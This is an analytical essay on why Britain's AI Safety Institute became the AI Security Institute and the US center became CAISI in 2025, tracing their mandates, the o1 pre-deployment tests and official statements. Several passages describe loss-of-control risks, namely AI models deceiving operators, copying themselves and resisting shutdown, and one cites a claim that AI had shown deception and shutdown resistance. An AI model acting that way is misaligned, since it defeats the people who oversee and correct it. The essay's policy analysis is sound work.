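# The 2025 renaming of the UK and US AI safety institutes and the turn toward security and competitiveness

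## What the safety institutes were set up to do

The AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the United States are government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Both began in November 2023 as AI safety institutes. On 14 February 2025 the British government changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name, keeping the abbreviation AISI. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which took its present name in autumn 2026. People disagree about whether these changes show official bodies moving away from reducing the risks of AI and toward winning a race to build it. Settling that requires knowing what the two governments asked of these bodies in 2023 and 2024, and which powers they withheld.

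### Britain: a taskforce becomes an institute

The UK institute grew out of a program with partly commercial aims. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, ministers put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce. (A foundation model is a general-purpose system that learns from large amounts of text, images or other data.) The aims in the government's announcement, which appears in insideHPC's *UK Announces £100M for AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023), included the "safe and reliable use" of the technology and making the UK "globally competitive" in it. *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023), by the law firm Akin Gump, highlights the further aim of building "sovereign" national capabilities.

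The British body's emphasis moved toward risk within months, and both of its name changes before 2025 reflected that. That June, ministers chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair and gave the Taskforce the lead on AI safety research, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. On 7 September they renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. The government told Parliament that the new name acknowledged the Taskforce's role in evaluating risk from frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. On 2 November the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which continued its safety research and testing. The science and technology ministry kept the rest of the Taskforce's mission, which was to find new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthen the UK's AI capabilities.

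Prime Minister Rishi Sunak made the case for the institute at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) argued that only the companies building AI models were testing their safety. Even those companies, he said, did not always understand what their models could become capable of, and competition pushed them to build quickly. He concluded that the state should not leave them "marking their own homework", especially on national security, which he said only governments could properly assess. But he thought a government could not write sensible laws about something it did not yet fully understand, so he chose "not to rush to regulate" and to build up the skill to test models first. He also expected leadership in safe AI to attract jobs and investment.

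The following week Sunak hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a joint text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control", and said developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety. On the second day a smaller group agreed to work together on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, but not China, and companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The group had not settled which models would be tested or when, as Axios noted in *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023).

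### America: an executive order and a center inside NIST

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. Its opening paragraphs cover a much wider range of harms than the Bletchley text, including fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and stifled competition as well as risks to national security.

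The order's more technical parts concern a narrower class, the "dual-use foundation model". Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples: a model that makes it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; one that enables powerful cyberattacks; and one that evades human control through deception. The third example is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. American policy therefore treated loss of control as a kind of security risk from the beginning.

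The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, had 270 days to produce guidelines, benchmarks for harmful capabilities and procedures for red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. Under a law on industrial production for national defense, developers had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and their red-team results. Until officials set other criteria, this requirement applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

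The White House created the US center by announcement, in *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), dated 1 November. It placed the center inside NIST and asked it to write guidelines and run evaluations of dangerous capabilities. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) also asked the center to develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content and provide test environments for outside researchers. The center continued to operate after President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Trump's replacement order, in the Federal Register (2025), told officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order.

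### The risks on the list and the missing power

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the fullest account of what either body was for, sets four areas for early tests. "Dual-use capabilities" covered the risk that people would deliberately use a model for cybercrime, mass disinformation or weapons. "Societal impacts" covered biased outputs, privacy, psychological harm and effects on democracy. "System safety and security" covered the strength of safeguards, at a time when determined users could already break them. "Loss of control" covered whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

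Harris's list for the US center included many of the same tasks but emphasized different ones. It covered dangerous capabilities and guidance on discrimination, privacy and the watermarking of AI-generated content, but did not explicitly mention loss of control. That came a year later, when the White House told the center in a National Security Memorandum of October 2024 to assess cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", and to address civil rights and discrimination "as appropriate". The Energy Department kept responsibility for nuclear risk. Security was therefore already prominent among the US center's official tasks before the Biden administration left office.

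The test plans left out some of the concerns raised in speeches and forewords. In her foreword to the British paper, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, warned that AI could upend labor markets and "concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few", but none of the four test areas covers either risk. The US center received no task concerning workers, though they were the subject of one of the eight principles in Biden's order.

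Neither institute could license or stop a model, which was the largest gap in their powers. British ministers wrote that the UK institute "is not a regulator", would not be responsible for release decisions and would not designate any system as safe. By their definition, an evaluation was not a pass/fail test. The US center was to write technical guidance for regulators who might be considering their own rules. The only compulsory element was Biden's reporting requirement, which obliged companies to inform the government but not to wait for a response.

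This was a choice, since stronger options had been proposed. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that several participants thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Participants also suggested presuming certain models dangerous until their developers proved them safe, which would create "gates" before deployment, and having governments test models early in training. They left all of these proposals to later summits in South Korea and France. Neither institute ever had the power to restrain AI development, so the renamings did not remove it.

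### From agreement to report

A testing body without legal powers needs the developer's consent. On 29 August 2024 the US center signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. These were the first such agreements between the US government and the industry, and the forerunners of the 2026 agreements. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the center would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release. Both sides would do joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and the center, working with the UK institute, would suggest safety improvements to the companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that the memoranda are not legally binding. They are voluntary, and a developer can let one lapse. The Bletchley testing deal served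 the same purpose in Britain, and by early 2024 UK AISI reported that it had started pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before its developer releases it.

In December 2024, the UK and US institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model. OpenAI gave them access for a limited time to a version that did not have all the safeguards of the public release. They tested its abilities in cyberattacks, biology, and software and AI development. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, staff asked the model questions, gave it tasks to carry out on its own with software tools, and had scientists watch it work. Experts from the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency helped with the American cyber tests.

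For the tasks, the evaluators wrote a program that sends the model a description of the goal and its tools. The model replies with a command, and the program runs it in a sandbox (a software environment closed off from other systems) and returns the result. This repeats until the model succeeds or runs out of steps. According to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the staff checked their setup by first trying a small development set of tasks and reading the records for faults. They then adjusted the prompts and ran the full set. Because some faults remained, they returned to the development set before running the full set again.

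Given ten attempts at each of 40 hacking challenges, o1 solved 45% at least once, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35%. Using the report's formula (the standard deviation across tasks divided by √(N−1)), the standard error for o1's score is about eight percentage points, so its lead is little more than one standard error. On tasks that involved improving machine-learning models, o1 scored 48% and the best earlier model 49%. The two institutes concluded that o1 was largely on a par with models already on the market, apart from some extra skill in cryptography challenges. They warned against taking the results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release".

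OpenAI received the findings before it released o1. In the United States, the October 2024 memorandum set out a separate process for informing the government. The center reports risks and possible remedies to the president's national security adviser, to other agencies where appropriate and to the developer, and sends the president a summary at least once a year. If any agency finds that a model could significantly harm public safety, the center passes the finding and any recommendations to the company. British ministers promised a looser arrangement in which the institute would share results with policymakers, regulators, companies and other countries as appropriate. In both countries, the body's formal role ends with the report. Even the president's instruction to test at least two models within 180 days was "subject to private sector cooperation".

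### Safety, security, standards and competitiveness

The argument over the new names is about the meaning of four words that officials often use together. The UK government's founding paper for its institute defined AI safety broadly, as the "understanding, prevention, and mitigation of harms from AI", whether deliberate or accidental. Safety work includes checking whether a model can copy itself to another computer and resist attempts to intervene.

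AI security had the much narrower meaning there of protecting AI systems from attackers, such as a foreign intelligence service trying to steal a model's weights. In everyday political use, "security" also covers national security, including what criminals or hostile states could do with a model.

Standards are agreed ways of building, measuring or describing something. In his order, Biden asked NIST to write a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organizations that use AI. Shared software can also create common methods. UK AISI released a free testing tool called Inspect, and the US center built its o1 hacking tests on it. A standard such as a benchmark can be used to expose a danger or to help a company sell its product.

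Competitiveness is about position relative to others. The April 2023 goal of a "globally competitive" UK is an example, and making AI less harmful would not be enough to meet it.

Safety and security overlap wherever a person might use a model to do damage. The o1 hacking tests were safety work by the British definition, but the National Security Agency staff who reviewed them saw them as security work. Ministers wrote in 2023 that both safety and security were "in scope" for the UK institute. An institute could therefore replace one word with the other and still run most of the same tests. The change would most threaten research on harms that involve no attacker, such as biased outputs or psychological harm to users. Research on loss of control could be kept or dropped, because loss of control requires no human attacker but Biden's order had already classed it under security.

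Competitive language alone is poor evidence of change, because officials used it from the start. Sunak promised jobs. Elizabeth Kelly, the US center's first director, called safety "essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation" when she announced the 2024 agreements, and in the October 2024 memorandum the White House linked testing to preserving American leadership in AI. In each case, safety was presented as a way to become more competitive. A real change would be for officials to treat safety work as something to cut for the sake of competitiveness, or to make competitiveness the testing body's own job.

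### Five kinds of change

A public body's name, written mandate, resources, published work and influence on decisions can each change without the others changing. It helps to decide in advance what would count as a shift from reducing risk toward winning an AI race, and what would only look like one.

| Kind of change | A move toward winning a race | A change that only resembles one |
|---|---|---|
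| Name | Words for growth or national advantage replace words for risk | "Security" replaces "safety" and the tests continue |
| Written mandate | Officials tell the body to promote domestic firms, or drop a risk that no other agency takes up | Ministers repeat the economic hopes of 2023 |
| Resources | Money and staff leave risk testing for industrial promotion | Cuts fall equally on the whole parent department |
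| Published work | Reports on rivals' weaknesses crowd out reports on dangers in domestic models | The body publishes less because its findings are sensitive |
| Influence on decisions | Officials set warnings aside to keep a lead over another country | A developer releases a model after tests find little new danger |

These five kinds of evidence do not deserve equal weight. A name is easy to change, and a minister may choose a new one to please an audience. Moving a budget or overriding a warning has more serious consequences, so it is better evidence of priorities. Published work is easy to count but incomplete. For example, the public summary of the o1 tests gives only American results for biology, with a note that the UK institute was not publishing its own findings in that field at the time.

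A body that gives up work on discrimination but keeps testing models for bioweapons and loss-of-control risks is still reducing risk, though people who care about discrimination have lost something real. Winning a race is a different goal because it depends on being ahead of someone. A body can pursue both goals, and one report on a foreign model may both warn users of a flaw and steer them toward a domestic product. The two goals can be distinguished by whether the body applies the same tests, with the same candor, to the leading domestic models.

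Influence is the hardest to observe, and the institutes formally had little of it at first. It has to be judged from particular cases, by whether a developer fixed a fault, delayed a launch or withheld a model after a test, and whether a minister or president acted on a warning. In December 2024 OpenAI received both governments' findings on o1 before launching it, but the decision to launch was still OpenAI's alone.

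## What the British government said it was changing

Labour had replaced Rishi Sunak's Conservatives in government by the time the UK institute changed its name. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of politicians, diplomats and military officials. An international AI summit had ended in Paris three days earlier, and several commentators attributed the new name to what Britain and the United States had done there.

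### Paris, three days earlier

The AI Action Summit was the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park, and its French hosts wanted a more optimistic meeting. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, they brought in more than 1,000 participants, compared with a cap of 100 at Bletchley, and built the program around investment, culture, the environment and wider access to AI. Safety almost disappeared from the official documents, though researchers at side events still discussed loss of control.

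In *Remarks*, the American vice president, JD Vance (2025), told the delegates he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He wanted to keep American AI the world's "gold standard", avoid regulation that could kill the industry, keep AI free from ideological bias and censorship, and use it to create jobs. Axios (2025) highlighted his remark that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety".

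Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed the closing declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but Britain and the United States refused. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the British government agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on national security. The Law Gazette noted that the American government gave no reasons, though CSIS reported that the United States disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, diversity and the environment.

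Downing Street denied that it was following Washington in refusing to sign the AI declaration. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's spokesperson was "not aware of the US reasons or position", according to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI's effects on society, told the BBC that he found it hard to see what ministers objected to. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners.

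The government's objection that the declaration did not adequately cover national security fits Kyle's next step, which was to rename the institute the AI Security Institute. But the government might have raised the same objection if it wanted to side with the United States without adopting American reasons, so the refusal does not show what its motive was.

### What Kyle added and what he dropped

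The government explained the change in four documents. On 14 February it published a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, and Kyle gave his Munich speech. On 24 February he made a written statement to Parliament and wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee.

The clearest addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. One of its subjects would be the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that reports of such material online had quadrupled in a year.

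The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of frontier models, meaning scientific skills that can serve peaceful or harmful ends. This was not entirely new, since the UK government had already said in the 2023 founding paper that the institute would draw on defense and national security experts.

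Kyle told the Munich audience he had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Earlier in the speech he had mentioned DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) had startled the industry in January. The founding paper also covered open models and included a promise to make the institute's work "available to the world" except where sharing would be unsafe. Kyle, however, said he could not discuss the new results publicly and would share them with allies.

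The omissions are easiest to see risk by risk.

| Risk | Founding paper, November 2023 | Documents of February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Tests of how far models help with cybercrime, biology, chemistry and acquiring weapons | Prominent in all four |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not among the four areas for early tests | Added, with a new team |
| Disinformation and manipulation | Tests of persuasion, large-scale disinformation and effects on democracy | Absent |
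| Bias and discrimination | Tests of biased outputs and systemic discrimination | Ministers rule out a focus on bias |
| Privacy and psychological harm | Tests planned | Absent |
| Weak safeguards | Tests of how attackers break them, and research on remedies | In the speech only: every model the institute tested was vulnerable |
| Loss of control | Tests of deception, self-copying and adapting to human intervention | Absent from the press release; present in the other three in varying words |

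Kyle never defined "security", but he must have meant something broader than the 2023 sense of protecting AI systems from attackers. He referred to "serious AI risks with security implications", and nearly all his examples were harms that people might do to others using AI.

The institute's website changed too. Politico listed the edits, and Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, included the list in *The AI Security era has begun*. Among the reasons for evaluating models, "societal resilience" replaced "societal impacts". References to "unequal outcomes" and "harming individual welfare" were removed, and keeping the public "safe and secure" replaced "public accountability". In 2023, ministers had justified having a public institute do the testing partly by the need for publicly accountable evaluations.

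### "Won't change"

In the press release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". In the same release, his department said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Both statements can be true only if the institute had not been focusing on those subjects before.

Kyle later argued roughly this, though his wording changed with each document. The department had used the future tense, which suggested a change. In Munich, Kyle used the present tense, saying that the institute's scientists "are not looking into freedom of speech". Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that their work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias, and that the new name reflected priorities they had "always focussed on". This last version is the easiest to defend because it would be true even if a small team had studied bias all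 along.

Good evidence contradicts the stronger versions. Bias was on the 2023 list of early tests. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Sunak as saying then that the institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) notes that the institute had also invited grant applications on the manipulation of public opinion and on bias in transport and emergency services.

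Yet Kyle was right about the institute's emphasis. Ian Hogarth, its chair since it was a taskforce, said it had focused on security from the start. Even the Center for Data Innovation, which criticised the renaming, agreed that the institute had always worked mainly on extreme risks such as biological weapons and cyber threats. The joint tests of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 did not cover social harms. The institute's main work could therefore continue while its official remit narrowed.

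Freedom of speech is an odd exclusion because it was never one of the four areas for early tests. The nearest items were disinformation and persuasion, and the exclusion removed no identifiable project from the institute's work. Three days before Kyle spoke, Vance had attacked European rules on "so-called misinformation" as censorship. Whatever its purpose, an assurance that British scientists would not examine speech would have been welcome in Washington.

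### Loss of control, document by document

The most important question about the new wording is whether it covers loss of control, because a narrow definition of security would leave out that catastrophic risk more easily than any other.

The press release doesn't mention the risk of losing human control over AI. Its examples are weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and in his quoted remarks Kyle promises protection from "those who would look to use AI against our institutions". Someone who read only the press release could reasonably conclude that the institute had dropped the subject. Meyer, whose article in *Fortune* first appeared on the evening before the speech, wrote that the institute no longer seemed to be concentrating on the potential for AI "running amok", and asked Hogarth why. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group,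 similarly complains that the new focus covered only harms with "a clear perpetrator". The group compared this to worrying only about who is flying an airplane and ignoring whether the airplane is safe. It argued that AI had already shown strategic deception and resistance to being shut down, and that people would soon rely on such systems in electricity grids and financial markets.

Kyle answered much of this in his Munich speech. He said the institute's scientists wanted to understand, among other things, "how AI could undermine human control". Citing the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, he said risks could come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He also said that losing oversight and control of advanced AI, particularly artificial general intelligence, would be "catastrophic" and "must be avoided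 at all costs". (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) This language was at least as emphatic as anything in the 2023 founding paper. Hogarth said in a comment reprinted by Transformer that the institute continued to take seriously the problem of keeping control of "AGI-like systems".

Kyle used milder wording with Parliament. In the written statement, he kept the passage about risks from the models themselves and added that the institute would be "critical to this mission", but he left out the words "control", "catastrophic" and "AGI". In the letter to Onwurah, Kyle (2025) repeated the passage about the models but dropped the sentence that gave the institute a role in dealing with those risks.

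Loss of control still appears in three of the four documents, but the speech is the only one in which Kyle both named it and described it as part of the scientists' research. None of the four includes the specific behaviors that ministers listed in 2023. The omission of loss of control from the press release looks more like a decision about publicity than about policy, since Kyle spoke so strongly on the subject the same day. But journalists work from press releases, and the first reports left readers believing that the government had given up on the problem.

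### Growth, and an agreement with Anthropic

The press release has "unleash growth" in its title. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* explains that the "Plan for Change" mentioned in the release was the Labour government's set of measurable objectives for the current Parliament. The government had published a separate plan for AI growth weeks earlier. Kyle told Axios that AI was a technology to "supercharge, not suppress". In Munich he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", then warned of catastrophe a few minutes later.

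Kyle combined the two themes by arguing that businesses will use AI only if they trust it, that they will trust it only if someone deals with its dangers, and that the economy will gain once they use it. Ministers had made a similar argument in 2023, when they wrote that safer AI would "pave the way for increased adoption". Kyle's assurance that testing was "not a barrier to market access" was not new in substance either, since the institute had never had any say over releases.

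The weekend before the speech, Kyle told *The Times* that the government would legislate to make the leading AI companies submit their models for testing before release, and that he did not expect President Trump to object. Transformer reported this alongside the renaming. Kyle did not repeat the promise, and none of the four documents mentions compulsory testing, which would have changed the institute's position far more than a new name.

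Kyle told both the Munich audience and Parliament that success depended on the democratic world "rallying together to maintain our leadership in AI". This is the closest the documents come to describing a race between countries, but he was speaking about what allied governments should do together and did not give the institute that job.

A new Sovereign AI unit elsewhere in Kyle's department took on the industrial part of the announcement. The unit's first product was an agreement with Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, which Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed on 13 February. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) sets out plans to explore the use of AI in online public services, science and support for start-ups, and to secure the supply chain for AI. Anthropic would also give officials data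 on how people use Claude at work. The memorandum is voluntary, has no legal force and gives the company no claim to government contracts. Kyle's department intended to seek similar agreements with other leading companies.

Under one clause of the memorandum, the institute would continue its research with Anthropic on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The stated purpose of reducing those risks is to enable "the significant AI opportunities". Anthropic also announced that it would keep working with the institute on evaluations and safeguards. The government was therefore seeking Anthropic's help with public services and economic growth while government scientists looked for dangers in Anthropic's models. Separate units did the two jobs, which gives some protection, but both answered to the minister who signed the deal. The memorandum gives no sign that Anthropic would be treated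 more gently, but it also sets out no safeguard against that.

### First reactions

Heidy Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, focused on the partnership with the defense laboratory, which she read as a sign that the government was turning toward using frontier AI in defense and national security. She argued that such models are vulnerable to cyberattack and that an adversary might extract sensitive training data from them. She feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would be used to approve systems before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships.

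The government describes the partnership more narrowly than Khlaaf does. Its stated purpose is to assess risks, and the four documents contain no plan for military use. Kyle's position on independence was nearly the opposite of hers. He told Parliament that the institute's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the leading companies. The institute could hardly do without those partnerships as long as access to models was voluntary, so Khlaaf's worry applied just as much under the old name.

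The loss of work on bias drew the widest criticism. Birtwistle said he was "deeply concerned" to see bias cut from the institute's scope, in a statement quoted at length in Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. He pointed out that the International AI Safety Report, which Kyle relied on for his warning about the models themselves, also treats bias, discrimination and privacy as well-established harms. He added that the public did not want AI without assurances of safety, and that he saw no plan for anyone else to take over the work on bias. Full Fact, a fact-checking organization, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations" and was particularly concerned about false information. Its response to the Paris refusal, *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), warns that ministers were leaving decisions about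 misleading AI-generated content to technology companies.

A government spokesperson replied, in SC UK's *More Than a Name*, that the institute's mandate was "now crystal clear" and put the institute where the public expected it to be. *Fortune* asked the government who would monitor bias from then on, but had not received an answer by the time of publication. Kyle wrote in the letter to Onwurah that his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of solutions to discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that organizations adopt AI responsibly.

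This partial answer shows that the department had not abandoned the subject. But as Kyle described them, the two programs help organizations that build or adopt AI, and neither involves government scientists testing the newest frontier models for bias. He offered no replacement for that testing, and he named no program or body that would continue the work on psychological harm and disinformation.

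The newsletter Transformer welcomed the narrower remit as a return to "catastrophic and existential risks". It argued that advocates had joined two causes since 2023, preventing catastrophe and making AI fair, and that opponents of the second had begun to reject both, so dropping the second might save the first. It still considered bias important, but thought progress on it had become politically impossible for the time being. It said bluntly that the immediate cause of the change was a British wish to please Trump. The argument rests mainly on American politics, where Republicans could block a safety program because they disliked one part of it. The British institute faced no such vote, though it depended on American companies and on its American counterpart.

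In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), a statement from ITIF, Ayesha Bhatti of its Center for Data Innovation said that the government should instead have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using AI. She said that renaming the existing body "achieves little" while other countries were concentrating on adoption. Her proposal would have given the institute the job of helping Britain compete. Ministers kept it focused on dangerous capabilities, and her disappointment is some evidence that in February 2025 they had not turned it into a body for promoting economic growth.

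### How far the announcement can be trusted

The four documents are good evidence of what ministers wanted different audiences to hear. Ministers talked to newspapers about crime and economic growth, gave security officials in Munich the warning about AGI, and gave members of Parliament a list of other programs that dealt with bias. Some commitments, including the new team and the instruction to test models from every country, were specific enough for outsiders to check later.

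The documents are much weaker evidence about the institute's daily work. They contain no budget or staff number for the criminal misuse team and no list of projects that would end. The law firm Pinsent Masons suggested that the refusal to sign in Paris might be "more about rhetoric and signals" than a major shift in policy, given that the government still promised legal guardrails for the most powerful systems. The new name may also be more of a signal than a major policy change.

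Nine months later, Rachovitsa (2025), in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, described a "sharp turn" and argued that the British and American governments were erasing the vocabulary of AI safety along with the expertise. The changes of vocabulary are well documented. Rachovitsa's further claim about what the institutes do, that both "now focus only on security risks", is too strong for the British one unless "security" covers nearly everything. UK AISI has since listed alignment (whether systems behave as intended), human influence and societal resilience among its research areas. In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, told Parliament that the possibility of losing control of advanced AI "warrants close attention" and that building the evidence on it was the institute's role (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*).

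## What the American government said it was changing

Peter Kyle explained the British change within ten days, while the American change took six months. President Trump set a new AI policy in January 2025, his commerce secretary renamed the US center and gave it new tasks in June, and the White House proposed further tasks in July. The center changed its name again in autumn 2026.

### Two orders in January

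Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists 78 documents he revoked. Biden's AI order is the 59th, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions related to the West Bank. Trump attacked diversity programs, immigration policy and "climate extremism" in the opening paragraphs but did not mention AI there.

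The revocation ended Biden's reporting requirement for developers but did not close the center. Trump also told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memorandums and recommend within 45 days which to rescind. That review covered the October 2024 memorandum that listed the center's testing tasks.

Three days later Trump set out a replacement policy in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He committed the country to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He wanted AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and he gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

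Biden's officials had also wanted to stay ahead and had presented testing as one way to do it. Trump went further by telling agencies to suspend, revise or rescind, where the law allowed, any measure under Biden's order that conflicted with his policy. He did not ask them to consider what risks a measure reduced. As written, the instruction let officials cut safety work for the sake of dominance, though Trump named no project to cut and did not mention the center.

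In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, December 2025), Trump described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". That description is hard to reconcile with Biden's order, which never required companies to get permission to release a model.

### Research agreements without "AI safety"

The new policy soon reached scientists outside the government. In early March 2025, according to the trade publication Biometric Update, NIST sent members of the center's consortium, a group of outside organizations, an updated research agreement that told them to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. In April, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the directive against "ideological bias" had begun to reach government scientists as well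 as their partners. She wrote that this raised questions about how Republican priorities could shape the evaluation of powerful AI systems at NIST, which has long guarded its reputation for staying out of politics.

A research agreement has more practical effect than a press release because it governs the partners' work. This agreement also went further than the January order, in which Trump objected to bias and social agendas but not to safety. Still, the new wording does not prove that any research stopped, because a partner could delete the phrase "AI safety" and continue to study how models fail.

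Officials were apparently less certain about the center's name than about its basic job. The administration was planning a name that still included "safety" on 29 May, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). An early draft of the press release gave the center largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work. Five days later, the Commerce Department announced a name without "safety" and did not explain why.

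### Six tasks

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the center "pro-innovation" and "pro-science", makes it industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and research on commercial AI, and gives it six tasks.

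| Task | Main purpose | Relation to the mandate of 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards | Risk reduction | Continues, but only for security |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and test for national security risks | Risk reduction | Continues |
| Assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition | Rivalry | New, apart from testing American models |
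| Look for security flaws, backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems | Rivalry and risk reduction | New as a separate task |
| Develop and run tests with defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Depends on the test | Continues |
| Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and ensure American dominance of international standards | Industry promotion | New |

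The second task preserves most of the center's existing work. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The October 2024 memorandum had already named all three, and the center's agreements with developers had always been voluntary.

Lutnick omitted "system autonomy", the item in that memorandum closest to loss of control. The words "such as" allow for its inclusion, but "demonstrable" could be used to exclude it, since much of the worry about loss of control concerns systems that don't exist yet. The center could still test whether a model deceives its operators or copies itself without departing from its instructions, because such behavior in a test would be demonstrable.

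Lutnick's task list dropped the social harms, with nothing on discrimination, privacy or the labeling of AI-generated content. Elizabeth Kelly, the center's first director, had made watermarking a focus in March 2024, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. Lutnick also named no agency that would take over the American work, whereas Kyle had named other British programs that dealt with bias.

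The tasks concerning adversaries are harder to classify. A backdoor is a hidden feature that lets someone take control of a system or trigger behavior its users don't expect, and finding one protects those users wherever the model was made. Knowing how far a rival has progressed can also reduce risk by helping officials estimate how soon a dangerous capability will spread. But Lutnick assigned the search for "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' systems, although an American model might behave that way too. He was more balanced in his introduction, where he promised to identify vulnerabilities and threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad".

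Opposing foreign regulation is the clearest departure from the old mandate. Nextgov reports that under Biden the center had also talked with allied countries about a level playing field for companies, so its international work had always had a commercial side. But agreeing on common rules with allies differs from arguing against their rules on behalf of American firms. The center now had to look for dangers in those firms' products while defending their interests abroad, and Lutnick offered no safeguard against that conflict.

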